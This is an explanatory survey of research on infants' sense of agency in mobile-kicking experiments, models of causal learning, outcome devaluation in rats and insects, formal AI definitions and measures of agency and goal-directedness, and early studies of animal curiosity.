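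In *From Movement to Action*, Zaadnoordijk and Hunnius describe an experiment that looked for the burst and for a neural sign of surprise in infants aged 3 to 4.5 months. Each infant wore motion sensors on all four limbs and an electrode cap that recorded brain activity (EEG), while a screen showed a picture of a mobile. The picture was still for the first two minutes. For the next three and a half, it wiggled and made a sound whenever the infant moved one chosen arm. For the last two, it was still again. The neural sign was the mismatch negativity, a dip in voltage that follows an unexpected event. The team expected it 200 to 350 milliseconds after the arm began to move. They compared the last phase with the first. In both, the infant moved its arm and nothing happened, so a difference between them could not come from the picture or the sound.

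The 36 infants who completed the connected phase moved more and more during it (p = .001), but as a group they showed no clear burst of movement afterwards (p = .20). The 22 with enough usable brain recordings showed no mismatch negativity on average.

The team then divided these 22 infants by whether their voltage in that window went down or up, because earlier work had shown that the response to an unexpected event changes from positive to negative between two and six months. The infants with the negative response had a more pronounced burst in the arm that had controlled the picture, relative to the other arm (p < .001). They had also favoured that arm more while it still controlled the picture. The two groups did not differ in age or in how steeply their movement had risen during the connected phase. Zaadnoordijk and Hunnius conclude that only some infants of this age had built a model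 of what their actions do.

The link between the brain response and the burst of movement is interesting because dividing the infants by voltage didn't guarantee it. But it emerged only after the planned group comparisons had found nothing, and 22 infants is a small sample to divide in two. The team also timed the EEG from the infant's own movements, so an infant that thrashes harder after disconnection might have a different waveform simply because it is moving differently. That could produce the same link even if the infant wasn't surprised.

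The 2019 argument also limits what a mismatch can show. If a match represents only that prediction and observation are equal, a mismatch represents only that they are unequal. A mismatch response after disconnection would show that the infant had expected the picture to wiggle, which is more than the babybot can do, but not that the infant knew it was the cause. Someone who expects thunder after lightning can also be surprised by silence without having caused either.

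The burst itself is hard to reproduce. *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption* (Diprossimo, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) replaced the mobile with a toy monkey that repeated an infant's sounds. Thirty infants aged five to six months made more and more sounds over three minutes with the toy. After the experimenter secretly switched it off, their sounds seemed to rise and then fall, but the pattern was not statistically significant. Another 25 infants didn't provide usable data, nearly all because they became upset. An earlier experiment, in which seven-month-olds heard a recorded vowel in response to their sounds, did find an increase after the interruption. Infants of five to six months also make more sounds when an adult who has been playing with them suddenly goes blank and unresponsive, but that may reflect months of experience with people.

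### Kicks and pauses

Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023), in *Meaning from movement and stillness*, used motion capture to track the mobile and the feet of 16 infants aged three to four months. They added a phase before the ribbon was connected, in which the experimenter moved the mobile. In this phase the infants moved their feet 34% less than at baseline, so the sight of a moving mobile doesn't simply excite infants into kicking.

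After one foot was connected to the mobile, the infants moved that foot about 6.4 metres per minute in the first minute and 10.1 in their most active minute. After disconnection, they moved it 10.3 metres per minute. Their kicking stayed at its peak but did not clearly rise above it. Sloan and colleagues take the continued kicking as a sign that the infants expected the mobile to respond and were trying to recover the connection.

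A slowly fading habit might look similar, since the phase after disconnection lasted only about a minute and a half on average. But each infant's busiest minute partly reflects chance, so an infant whose tendency to kick hadn't changed should have kicked a little less afterwards. The average did not fall, which suggests that something kept the kicking up, though it could have been frustration or general fussiness, which tends to increase during these sessions.

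The pauses may be more informative. When the mobile first responded, infants typically froze, waited for it to stop, then kicked again. While tethered to it, they typically moved for about 3.2 seconds at a time and paused for about 2.3. Sloan and colleagues point out that an infant who never stopped kicking couldn't rule out that something else was moving the mobile.

But infants also froze when the experimenter moved the mobile, so the pauses may be a reaction to an unfamiliar sight and not an experiment. A pause provides useful information whether or not the infant learns from it. Studies by Watson, in which a pillow under the infant's legs controlled the mobile, provide some evidence that infants do learn from it. Sen and Gredebäck report that learning depended both on how often the mobile moved in response to the infant and on how often it moved without the infant causing it. However,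 this also has a simple explanation. If the babybot's rule also applied to holding still, every unprompted swing would reinforce holding still and make kicking relatively less attractive.

Sloan and colleagues also tried to find the moment of discovery by locating the point at which each infant's kicking accelerated most. Some infants changed abruptly and early, while others changed slowly. One boy's rate of movement nearly doubled about 95 seconds after he was connected to the mobile. One girl was still gradually speeding up six minutes in. Both would count as having learned under the usual criterion, which requires kicking to reach one and a half times its baseline rate. In Scientific American's *How Do Babies Realize They Can Influence the World?*, Sloan and Kelso add that one infant doubled her activity but showed no sign of discovering her influence.

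They describe the abrupt change as an "aha" moment, and the 2023 paper calls it the emergence of conscious agency. The measurements don't support such strong claims. *Dynamical systems model of development of the action differentiation in early infancy* summarises a mathematical model by Kelso and Fuchs in which the mobile's movement strengthens the limb movement that produced it. When a parameter of the model passes a critical value, limb and mobile suddenly settle into a highly active joint rhythm. Nothing in the model makes predictions or could realise anything. We would therefore expect a sudden jump in kicking from a strong enough feedback loop as well as from an insight.

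### Surprise with and without a causal score

Unlike the babybot, two recent simulations predict the results of movements. The one by Spisak and colleagues is a small neural network that controls four limbs through 600 simulated muscle commands and predicts what the mobile will do. A table records how interesting each level of activity is for each limb. If the result of a movement differs from the prediction by more than a set threshold, interest in that level of activity rises to its maximum of 1. If the prediction was about right, interest falls by 0.1. The network is trained both to predict better and to move in the most interesting way available, so it keeps trying movements whose results it can't yet predict. It receives no reward when the mobile moves.

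In 20 runs per condition, the simulated infants came to move the connected limb more than their other limbs. They also moved more than simulated infants whose mobile replayed movements from another run. Both results agree with data from six-month-olds, though the simulation took over a minute to single out the limb and real infants did it almost at once. After disconnection, there was on average a burst of movement when the mobile's response had been proportional to the movement, but not when it had been all or nothing. Individual runs varied. These mixed results are reasonably similar to the inconsistent findings in infants.

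When the researchers stopped the network from learning to predict, it could no longer single out the connected limb. They suggest that infants may also need prediction to do this. But the babybot singles out the limb without predicting, so the result shows only that their network needs prediction.

Xu and Triesch wanted a model that finds out for itself which action affects what, without a programmer telling it that a moving mobile is good. For each limb, it learns the range of outcomes that follow when the limb moves, the range when it stays still, and the range overall. It then calculates a causal score:

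*C* = *W*₂(*p*(outcome | action), *p*(outcome))

*W*₂ is the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. To calculate it, sort the outcomes in each distribution from lowest to highest, pair them off, and take the square root of the average squared difference:

*W*₂ = √(average of (*q*₁(τ) − *q*₂(τ))² over all τ from 0 to 1)

Here *q*(τ) is the value that a fraction τ of the outcomes fall below.

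For example, suppose the mobile's movement is 5 when the connected leg moves and 0 otherwise, and the leg moves 20% of the time. Overall, 80% of outcomes are 0 and 20% are 5. After a kick, all outcomes are 5, so the sorted lists differ by 5 over 80% of their length, and the score for kicking is √(0.8 × 25), or about 4.5. When the leg stays still, all outcomes are 0, and the score is √(0.2 × 25), or about 2.2. The model averages these to get 3.4 for the leg. An arm that moves independently of the leg has the same mixture of outcomes whether it moves or not, so its score is 0. The further a limb's score is above the average for all limbs, the more often the model moves it. With these scores, it would next move the leg about 93% of the time and each of the other limbs about 30%.

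On its own, this score produces the rise in kicking but no burst. To get one, Xu and Triesch add a surprise term:

tendency to move = *C* + α × surprise

Surprise is high when an outcome falls in a region where past outcomes have been rare. When the mobile is disconnected, a kick is followed by 0 instead of the usual 5, so surprise jumps and the leg moves more. As the model adapts to the new outcome, surprise and kicking both decline. With α set to 10, the simulated kicking closely matched published data from infants. But Xu and Triesch chose that value by searching for a good fit, so the match is only a weak test of the model.

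### Where the rival models fail

Xu and Triesch more usefully describe two situations in which the models make different predictions. In one, the inverted case, the mobile moves by itself and stops when the connected leg moves. Their reinforcement agent moves its unconnected limbs more and the connected leg less, because movements of the connected leg never receive credit, while arm movements receive it whenever the leg is still. The causal model moves the connected leg more, because what the mobile does still depends strongly on whether that leg moves.

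In the bimodal case, moving the leg makes the mobile less predictable. Without a kick it barely moves, and with one it swings strongly in either of two directions. This defeats a model that looks for control by asking how much an action reduces uncertainty about the outcome:

controllability = average over actions of (H(outcome) − H(outcome | action))

Kicking increases the uncertainty here, and the model fails to detect the link. The causal model detects the link because it tests only whether the outcomes differ.

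This failure may be due to the particular formula, which gives kicking and stillness equal weight however often each occurs. If it weighted them by frequency, it would be the standard measure of mutual information, which is above zero whenever the outcome depends on the action. The inverted case can also be solved without any causal score, since simply repeating whatever is followed by a change would favour the leg that stops the mobile. Neither case has been tested with infants. If infants did move the connected leg more in the inverted case, that would be evidence against the idea that they kick because they like to see the mobile move, but it wouldn't show that they represent themselves as the cause.

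It's also debatable how well the causal score measures causation. It measures whether outcomes differ when the leg moves, which is the same as the leg's effect only if nothing else influences both the movement and the outcome. If a father leaned over the crib, exciting the infant into kicking and also shaking the mobile, the score would be high even though the kicks did nothing. Xu and Triesch assume that there are no such common causes, and in their simulation the model's partly random choice of movements helps to rule them out. The score also compares the outcomes of kicking with outcomes overall, including those of kicking, rather than with the outcomes of doing nothing. A model that kicked constantly would find no difference, so it needs pauses to detect its effect, as Sloan and colleagues suggest infants do.

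### Does the burst need a causal model?

Infants who move a mobile probably don't know that they are the cause. In Xu and Triesch's simulation, the causal score without surprise leads only to a gradual decline, and the surprise term could be added to any model that makes predictions. Spisak and colleagues' network sometimes produces a burst even though it has no causal score.

A burst may not even require a prediction. A feedback controller like the one that reproduced the zebrafish larvae's harder swimming could also produce a burst of kicking. The babybot could be given a preferred amount of mobile movement and made to kick harder the further the mobile falls short of it. While the ribbon is connected, the babybot would learn which leg works and kick just enough. After disconnection, the shortfall would grow and it would kick harder with that leg, until enough failures had weakened the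 habit. This hypothetical device should show a brief burst specific to one limb without predicting anything. It wouldn't explain why the burst goes with a mismatch response in the brain, so it matters whether that finding can be repeated in a larger group.

Zaadnoordijk and colleagues mention a complementary test, in which the mobile moves although the infant hasn't. An infant that thinks of itself as the cause might be surprised, though they suspect the test is too advanced for young infants. The test is also imperfect, since someone who knows that she moves the mobile can still accept that a draught might move it too.

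### Monkeys and chimpanzees with cursors

Monkeys and apes can't describe their sense of agency either, but experimenters can train them to indicate which of two things they control. In a 2011 study by Kaneko and Tomonaga, chimpanzees used a trackball to move one cursor while another replayed recorded movements, and they could then pick the cursor they had been moving. The recordings were of the same kind of activity, so the chimpanzees couldn't rely on one cursor looking more alive than the other. In 2012, Couchman reported a similar result for rhesus monkeys, which usually fail the mirror test. They moved an icon with a joystick while a second icon partly matched their movements, and, like human volunteers, they could identify the one they controlled.

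These animals used the match to make a choice, which is more than the infants did by looking longer at one video than another. But the training may have supplied what Zaadnoordijk and colleagues say a match lacks. A monkey that gets food for choosing the icon that follows its hand can learn "pick the one that goes with my hand" without representing its hand as the cause of the icon's movement. A short program that compared the joystick signal with each icon's path would also pass. It would be stronger evidence if a monkey that lost track of its icon during another task moved the joystick just to see which icon followed, without ever having been rewarded for checking.

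## Is the action done for the sake of its outcome?

A monkey that picks the right icon for food may be acting to get the food, or out of a habit built up by past rewards. Psychologists who study animal learning separate the two by changing the outcome, or its link to the action, and watching whether the action changes too. This makes their test stricter than observing the correct choice alone.

*The Intentionality of Animal Action* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1990) sets out two criteria for goal-directed action. An action is goal-directed if it depends on the animal's knowledge that the action produces the outcome, and on how much the animal currently wants that outcome. Experimenters test the first criterion by making the outcome depend less on the action, or not at all, which is called contingency degradation. They test the second by making the outcome less attractive, which is called outcome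 devaluation. A goal-directed animal should act less in both cases.

Behaviour that looks purposeful may not be done for the sake of its outcome. Heyes and Dickinson discuss an experiment by Hershberger in which a chick's food bowl moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as fast, so the bowl got further away when the chick ran towards it and caught up when the chick walked away. The chicks kept running towards the food, which suggests that knowledge of what running achieves doesn't control a chick's approach to food. The tethered flies that learned to steer with the opposite turns did better at a roughly similar problem.

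### Rats and spoiled food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. Later, with no lever available, the experimenters paired one of the foods with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. For some rats this was the food from the lever, and for others it was the other food. The experimenters then returned the lever, but pressing it produced nothing. The rats that had learned to dislike the food from the lever pressed less than the others.

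Both groups had been ill and come to dislike a food, so a general loss of appetite or energy can't explain the difference. The rats had also never received food they already disliked after pressing the lever. They seem to have combined two facts they learned at different times: that the lever produces this food and that this food is now unpleasant.

Some invented numbers show what this rules out. Suppose 80% of presses bring a pellet, and a pellet is worth 1 to a hungry rat. One kind of learner keeps a running estimate of how good pressing has been:

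new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

With enough training, one kind of learner, which computer scientists call model-free, stores a value close to 0.8 for pressing the lever and nothing about pellets. A second kind, called model-based, stores the chance of a pellet separately from the pellet's current value and multiplies them when it has to choose (0.8 × 1 = 0.8). So far, the two press equally often.

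Now suppose nausea lowers the value of a pellet to −0.5. The first learner still stores "lever = 0.8", because nothing has happened at the lever to change it, so it keeps pressing. The second computes 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4 and stops at once.

This is why Adams and Dickinson withheld the food during the test. If the lever had still delivered pellets, which were now unpleasant, the first learner's stored value would have fallen towards −0.4, dropping below zero after about eleven presses. Over a whole session, the two learners would have behaved much alike. Without pellets, the first learner's value still falls, to about 0.28 after ten presses. But it falls just as fast in a rat that has learned to dislike the other food, so this kind of learner produces no difference between the groups.

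Contingency degradation is harder to interpret. Hammond (1980) rewarded thirsty rats with water for pressing a lever, then made water equally likely when they didn't press. Water followed a press as often as before, but pressing no longer made it more likely, and the rats pressed less. They might have pressed less because the free water kept them busy drinking. Dickinson and Mulatero (1989) dealt with this by giving rats two actions that earned different rewards. Free deliveries of one reward mainly reduced the action that had earned it.

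However, the rat experiences the new arrangement during the test. If a learner stored one value for pressing and another for waiting, the two values would become equal, and it would stop pressing if pressing took any effort. It wouldn't need to know what either action produces. Most of the evidence that an action is done for the sake of its outcome therefore comes from devaluation tests without feedback.

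### Long training and habit

Rats can stop passing the devaluation test after more training. In *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams (1982) let some rats earn 100 pellets by pressing a lever and others earn 500, then made the pellets unappealing to them. The rats that had earned 100 pressed less afterwards, but those that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked the pellets, as if pressing had become a habit that no longer depended on its outcome.

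The reward schedule also matters. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) found that rats stayed sensitive to devaluation when food depended on how many times they had pressed, but lost that sensitivity when food became available only after varying periods. On the second schedule, pressing faster earns hardly any more food, so the rat has less chance to notice that its pressing makes a difference.

It's less certain how general the effect of long training is. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce it in people.

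These results make it hard to tell what a failed test shows about whether a system is an agent. Someone who absent-mindedly drives to the office on a day off is also insensitive to the value of arriving there, but that doesn't mean she can't act for a purpose. Passing the test shows that an animal can act for the sake of an outcome. But because the test covers only one action at one stage of training, an animal that fails may just not have been acting for the outcome that time.

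### Devaluation in insects

Devaluation experiments on invertebrates are rare, and much of the best evidence is about responses to signals rather than actions that produce a reward. Mizunami, Hirohata and colleagues (2019), in *Development of behavioural automaticity by extended Pavlovian training in an insect*, trained crickets to associate an odour with water. Crickets that had drunk their fill no longer responded to the odour if they had received only a little training, but still responded if their training had been extended.

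This closely resembles the change in the rats. The well-trained crickets also show that a stomach full of water doesn't simply make a cricket inactive. But a cricket might respond to the odour in proportion to its thirst without expecting water in particular, and long training would then make the response independent of thirst. To rule this out, an experimenter could teach a cricket two odours for two different rewards, give it as much as it wants of one reward, and see whether it loses interest only in the matching odour.

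Balleine (1992) found that rats trained while hungry kept pressing for food when they were no longer hungry, unless they had previously eaten that food while well fed. They had to learn by eating it that the food was worth less when they weren't hungry. If hunger had directly controlled their pressing, they would have pressed less as soon as they were no longer hungry.

The fly larvae that tracked an odour only when it signalled an improvement also seem to use the value of an outcome. But, like the crickets, they were following a signal and hadn't learned that an action of theirs produced the reward. Adult flies do learn which of their turns bring heat, and *Mushroom bodies regulate habit formation in Drosophila* (Brembs, 2009) reports that longer training makes this learning more rigid. Brembs measured rigidity by whether the learning carried over to a new situation, not by whether it survived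 a change in the value of the outcome.

Passing the devaluation test doesn't require a nervous system either. The test excludes systems that store only the value of an action, but a system that multiplies two numbers can pass. Suppose the owner of the solar panel sells its power, and the controller receives the current price over the internet. The controller multiplies the price by its estimate of the power gained from a nudge, and nudges the panel only if the result is more than the cost of the nudge. When the price drops to zero, it stops nudging at once, without first having to sell any power at that price.

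### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar idea to define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions affected the world differently. The paper's example of a non-agent is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe but wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

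They turn the definition into a procedure, which they illustrate with a mouse on three squares in a row. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the square it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other with probability 0.25. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

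0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the two figures swap, and a mouse that knows this should choose left. The same happens if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

The procedure begins with a list of variables, which here are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism that determines how it comes about. For the choice this is the mouse's decision rule, for the position it is the slipperiness of the ice, and for the cheese it is where the cheese tends to be. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time while holding the others fixed, and draws an arrow whenever another mechanism changes in response. Two further experiments pick out the arrows that indicate a goal:

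1. Remove all the further effects of the suspected goal. If the decision rule still responds to changes in how the goal comes about, the system values it for itself and not for what it leads to.
2. Remove all the effects of the decision. If the decision rule then stops responding, it had been responding because of those effects.

The cheese meets both conditions, so the procedure labels it as a goal and the mouse's choice as a decision. The mouse's position does not meet the first condition, because the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice if its position no longer affected the chance of getting cheese. Position is therefore only a means.

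The mouse chooses before it slides or eats, but the diagram can still have arrows from the cheese and the ice to the decision rule. Each arrow starts from a standing fact, such as where cheese tends to be, which the mouse can learn in advance.

A thermostat fails the test because its rule doesn't respond to changes in what the heater does. If an engineer altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. The procedure therefore draws no arrow and doesn't classify the thermostat as an agent. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the altered heater, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say much the same about a program trained by reward. The training process would have produced a different policy if the environment had been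 different, but the finished policy, once frozen, generally wouldn't adapt.

The solar controller does better because it adapts when its wires are swapped. If its nudges had no effect on the power, it would have nothing to adapt to. On this definition it counts as an agent whose goal is more power.

A learner that stores only "lever = 0.8" also meets the definition, provided it keeps learning. In Kenton and colleagues' more concrete version of the example, the mouse adapts over repeated trials, and the experimenter measures its decision rule after learning has settled. A learner that updates a stored value would eventually switch to the better side. The definition therefore requires that behaviour come to fit its consequences given enough experience, while devaluation without feedback tests whether behaviour changes before the system has experienced the new consequences. Even a rat with a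 firm habit would presumably meet the definition if the experimenters kept feeding it nauseating pellets.

In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) build on the same definition, but require a system to represent how its actions relate to outcomes, as well as to act towards an objective and adapt. This brings the definition closer to the rat experiments. They treat the requirement as a matter of degree, from simple correlations, through predicting what an action will do, to imagining what would have happened had the system acted differently. A thermostat has none of these. A stored value for pressing a lever is at best a very crude version, because it records how good pressing has been but not what pressing produces.

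Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right decisions and goals, but only under assumptions that few animals meet. For instance, the agents must always choose the best option and be able to learn about every change. The procedure can also merge two agents into one, as it does when a person and a robot assistant pursue exactly the same goal.

### Agent or device?

Changing how the world works is often impractical, and an observer may have only a record of what a system did. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two explanations of such a record. The device hypothesis is that the system follows a rule that maps what it senses to what it does, and the agent hypothesis is that it pursues a goal, with some mistakes. The observer starts by giving each a 50% chance, so the odds after seeing the record equal the likelihood ratio of the two hypotheses.

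The test used a triangle moving through a simulated grid of corridors that contained four coloured balloons. Under the device hypothesis, the triangle could react only to the square in front of it and to its own last move. Under the agent hypothesis, it wanted to reach one of the balloons. The table gives the misfit of each hypothesis, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the triangle's path. A lower misfit is better, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the better-fitting hypothesis by about 2.7.

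| Path | Misfit as a device | Misfit as an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaching a distant balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

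For the straight path, the difference of 6.85 makes the agent hypothesis about 940 times as likely as the device hypothesis. The roundabout path is also classified as an agent's, because a simple rule would be so unlikely to reach that balloon. The random path fits neither hypothesis. A model that gave each of the four directions an equal chance at every step would fit it better than both, with a misfit of 138.6, but the method can only classify a path as an agent's or a device's.

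The result also depended on the choice of hypotheses in another case, where the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The misfit was 92.1 for an agent that had to keep a single goal and 64.5 for a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to switch goals occasionally, its misfit fell to 30.3. Similarly, the circling triangle might well have looked like an agent if "going round in circles" had been on the list of possible goals.

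The thermostat is a borderline case because "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple a description as "keep the room near the set temperature". The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is purely reactive, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of it than the long list of its numerical settings.

Kenton and colleagues object that this method considers only what a system actually does, so it could mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent. Similarly, a newly trained rat and a rat with a habit may press in exactly the same pattern before the food is spoiled, and no analysis of that pattern could tell them apart. The method could still use a record of what the rats did after the food was spoiled.

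### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal, with some randomness, than by assuming it chooses blindly:

score = average of log₂(probability given the goal ÷ probability under random choice)

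If the mouse always goes to the side where cheese is likelier, the score is 1 bit per choice. If it does so nine times out of ten, the score is 0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.53 bits. If it chooses at random, the score is zero. The score is also zero when the system's choices can't affect the goal. A mouse that always turns right out of habit would also score 1 bit per choice while the cheese stays on the right, so the score is most informative when the observer measures it across several arrangements, including some with the cheese on the left.

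A system may also often fail to reach a goal because the task is too hard for it, even if it tries as hard as it can. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) account for this by measuring how well each model did on parts of a task, such as gathering information or carrying out a plan. They used these results to estimate how well the model should do on the whole task if it applied its abilities fully. Most models fell short of that estimate. The shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts that urged the models to try harder made only a moderate difference.

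These were models from early 2025 or before, and much more capable ones have appeared since. The results for any one model are therefore less useful now than the finding that ability and goal-directedness can come apart. (A language model could also get a high score by imitating how people pursue goals in text.)

### Does the answer depend on the observer?

So far, the thermostat has failed one test, passed the same test when considered together with its designers, and been a borderline case on another. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that such disagreements are unavoidable because any judgement about agency depends on a reference frame, a set of choices the observer makes beforehand. The paper starts from the conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed, splits the last one into having a goal and adapting to pursue it, and argues that each condition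 depends on such a choice.

They illustrate the boundary between a agent and its surroundings with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. A stick in a person's hand may be part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. They rely on Kenton and colleagues for the source of action. Kenton and colleagues accept that their procedure can label different things as decisions and goals when the list of variables changes. If the observer leaves the cheese off the list in the mouse example, the procedure labels the mouse's position as the goal.

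An observer can describe any system as having a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the room to 20 degrees", and any behaviour is consistent with a system that values every outcome equally. The observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to decide which of these descriptions are meaningful. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A system with a fixed rule to heat a cold room and cool a warm one adapts if a change in output is enough, but not if the rule itself has to change.

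The argument is informal, and Abel and colleagues say that they have neither a precise definition of a reference frame nor a proof. Their examples show that whether a system counts as an agent can depend on the reference frame, but not that an observer can get any answer by choosing the right frame. If the boundary is drawn tightly around the rock in the pipe, the rock doesn't adapt to a wider pipe. To get an agent, the observer has to include whoever would have picked a different rock, and the claim is then about a different system. The thermostat's two verdicts are compatible because they are also about different systems.

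A result can depend on a frame and still be a fact about the world. For example, a passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the platform, and anyone can check both. Adams and Dickinson in effect fixed their frame before the test. The system was the individual rat, the suspected goal was the food, and adapting meant pressing the lever less before tasting the spoiled food there. The rats could fail by this standard, and did so after long training.

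Abel and colleagues call the observer's choices "arbitrary", and this is the more difficult part of the objection. They leave open whether some principle could justify one frame over another, for instance because it gives better predictions. Some biologists would look for the frame in the organism itself. *A Matter of Time* (Amahury J., 2026), for example, defines goal-directedness as maintenance biased towards staying viable.

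### Is behaviour enough?

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject the idea that agency depends on a frame, because agency would then belong to the observer's perspective and not to the system. This objection identifies a drawback of the view more than it refutes it. Their main criticism, however, is of inferring agency from behaviour alone, since systems with very different mechanisms can perform equally well and bad luck can hide an ability. For example, the best poker player at the table may lose because of her cards, and to recognise her skill an observer has to consider what she would have done with a different hand.

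They propose to look instead at how a system transforms its input, and distinguish three classes:

- Class I systems react without memory. The output is the input multiplied by some factor, plus noise.
- Class II systems have an internal state, so the output also depends on past inputs, but the rule for combining them is fixed.
- Class III systems change the rule itself in response to their own earlier output.

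A Class III system applies a rule *T*ₜ to its input *I*ₜ to produce the output *R*ₜ = *T*ₜ(*I*ₜ) + noise. It then updates the rule based on that output, so that *T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ). Kagan and colleagues consider Class III necessary but not sufficient for agency.

Simulations of a thermostat-like switch and two memristors, which are electrical components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them, illustrate the classes. One memristor follows a fixed law, while the other slowly adjusts the strength and offset of its input to keep its internal activity near a target. As the input oscillated faster, the fixed-law memristor's response settled to a constant strength, while the adaptive one's grew. In a separate run, where the input switched abruptly between two levels, the adaptive memristor's output lagged further and further behind.

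The adaptive memristor is in the top class of the hierarchy, although it doesn't pursue anything outside itself and has no estimate of what its output achieves. The solar controller is also in that class because it revises its slope after every nudge. Both imagined rats are too, because experience changes "lever = 0.8" as well as "80% of presses bring a pellet". The hierarchy can therefore be used to rule out simple reflexes, but not to distinguish a habit from an action done for its outcome.

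The hierarchy also does not fully avoid the problem of frames. Kagan and colleagues put "classical on/off" thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers often use both names for a controller that is either fully on or fully off. Perhaps they count the bang-bang thermostat as remembering whether it is already on. If so, a thermostat's class depends on whether the observer treats its switch position as memory.

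Their simulations also study behaviour, since they measure memory and adaptation by comparing inputs with outputs. Their argument therefore counts against judging a system by how well it performs in ordinary conditions, not against behavioural evidence in general. Devaluation meets their demand to consider other possible circumstances, because the experimenter creates those circumstances and observes what the animal does. An engineer could still build a machine to pass the test, but rats were not designed to pass it, and the obvious simpler mechanism, a stored value, predicts the wrong result.

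### Reading beliefs and preferences directly

Devaluation would hardly be necessary if an observer could look inside a system and find separate records of what it expects and what it wants. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose examining AI systems in roughly this way. They require an agent's actions to rest on its beliefs and desires, follow rationally from them, and be explainable by them. In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, a system chooses the action with the lowest expected free energy. Roughly, this quantity is low when the system expects an action to bring observations it prefers or to reduce its uncertainty. Such a system stores its beliefs and preferences as separate sets of numbers, which an observer can read.

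Such a system should pass the devaluation test easily. If someone changes its preference for cheese, its next choice takes the change into account without any new experience, much as the second imagined rat recalculates 0.8 × current value. But Wilson and colleagues don't use this as their measure of agency. They use empowerment, which is the greatest amount of information, in bits, that a system's choice of action could carry about what it observes next:

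empowerment = maximum over ways of choosing of *I*(action; next observation)

The calculation is for a simulated agent in a small maze. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue. One side has cheese and the other gives a shock, and each side is equally likely to have the cheese. The agent can't leave a side once it has entered. The cue shows which side has the cheese.

At the start, left and right look the same to the agent, because each leads to cheese or a shock with equal probability. It effectively has two options, so its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If it goes straight to one side, its observations stay the same from then on whatever it does, so its empowerment is 0. If it visits the cue first, it can predict the outcome of each of its three actions, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. Wilson and colleagues call these three states intermediate, low and high agency.

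These figures measure how much control the agent believes it has, not whether it acts for the sake of an outcome. The calculation leaves out the agent's preferences, so spoiling the cheese wouldn't change any of the figures. Wilson and colleagues note that if preferences were included, an agent that likes cheese would always score 0, because it would always make the same choice. Someone who walks into a room and finds the door locked behind her has lost control over what happens next, but she is no less an agent in Heyes and Dickinson's sense.

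The scores also depend on what counts as an observation. In a standard software version of the same maze, the agent's observations include its own position, so all three actions lead to different observations from the start. Its empowerment is therefore at the maximum before it has learned anything about where the cheese is.

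## What shows that an animal is curious?

The agent in that maze has a practical reason to visit the cue, because the cue helps it get the cheese. If the doors to both sides were locked, it could still find out where the cheese was but couldn't use that information. An animal that still made the trip, and gave something up to do so, would seem to want the information for its own sake. Researchers who study animal curiosity try to create this kind of situation, and they disagree mostly about whether the animals had some other reason to look.

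### Harlow's puzzles

In 1950, the American psychologist Harry Harlow described rhesus monkeys that worked on a mechanical puzzle without reward. *Natural curiosity* (Nagel, 2023) reports that the puzzle had six catches, clasps and levers that the monkey had to work in the right order. The monkeys could see from the start that there was no food inside. They kept working until they could open the puzzle reliably, and Harlow wrote that they improved much as hungry or thirsty animals do when working for a reward.

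Theories that explained behaviour by physical needs and the avoidance of harm could not easily explain this. A defender could say that the monkeys had learned to associate handling things with finding food. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne later replied that animals start to explore too early in life for this to be the reason. He added that they sometimes investigate new things even when this is dangerous, or before dealing with hunger or thirst.

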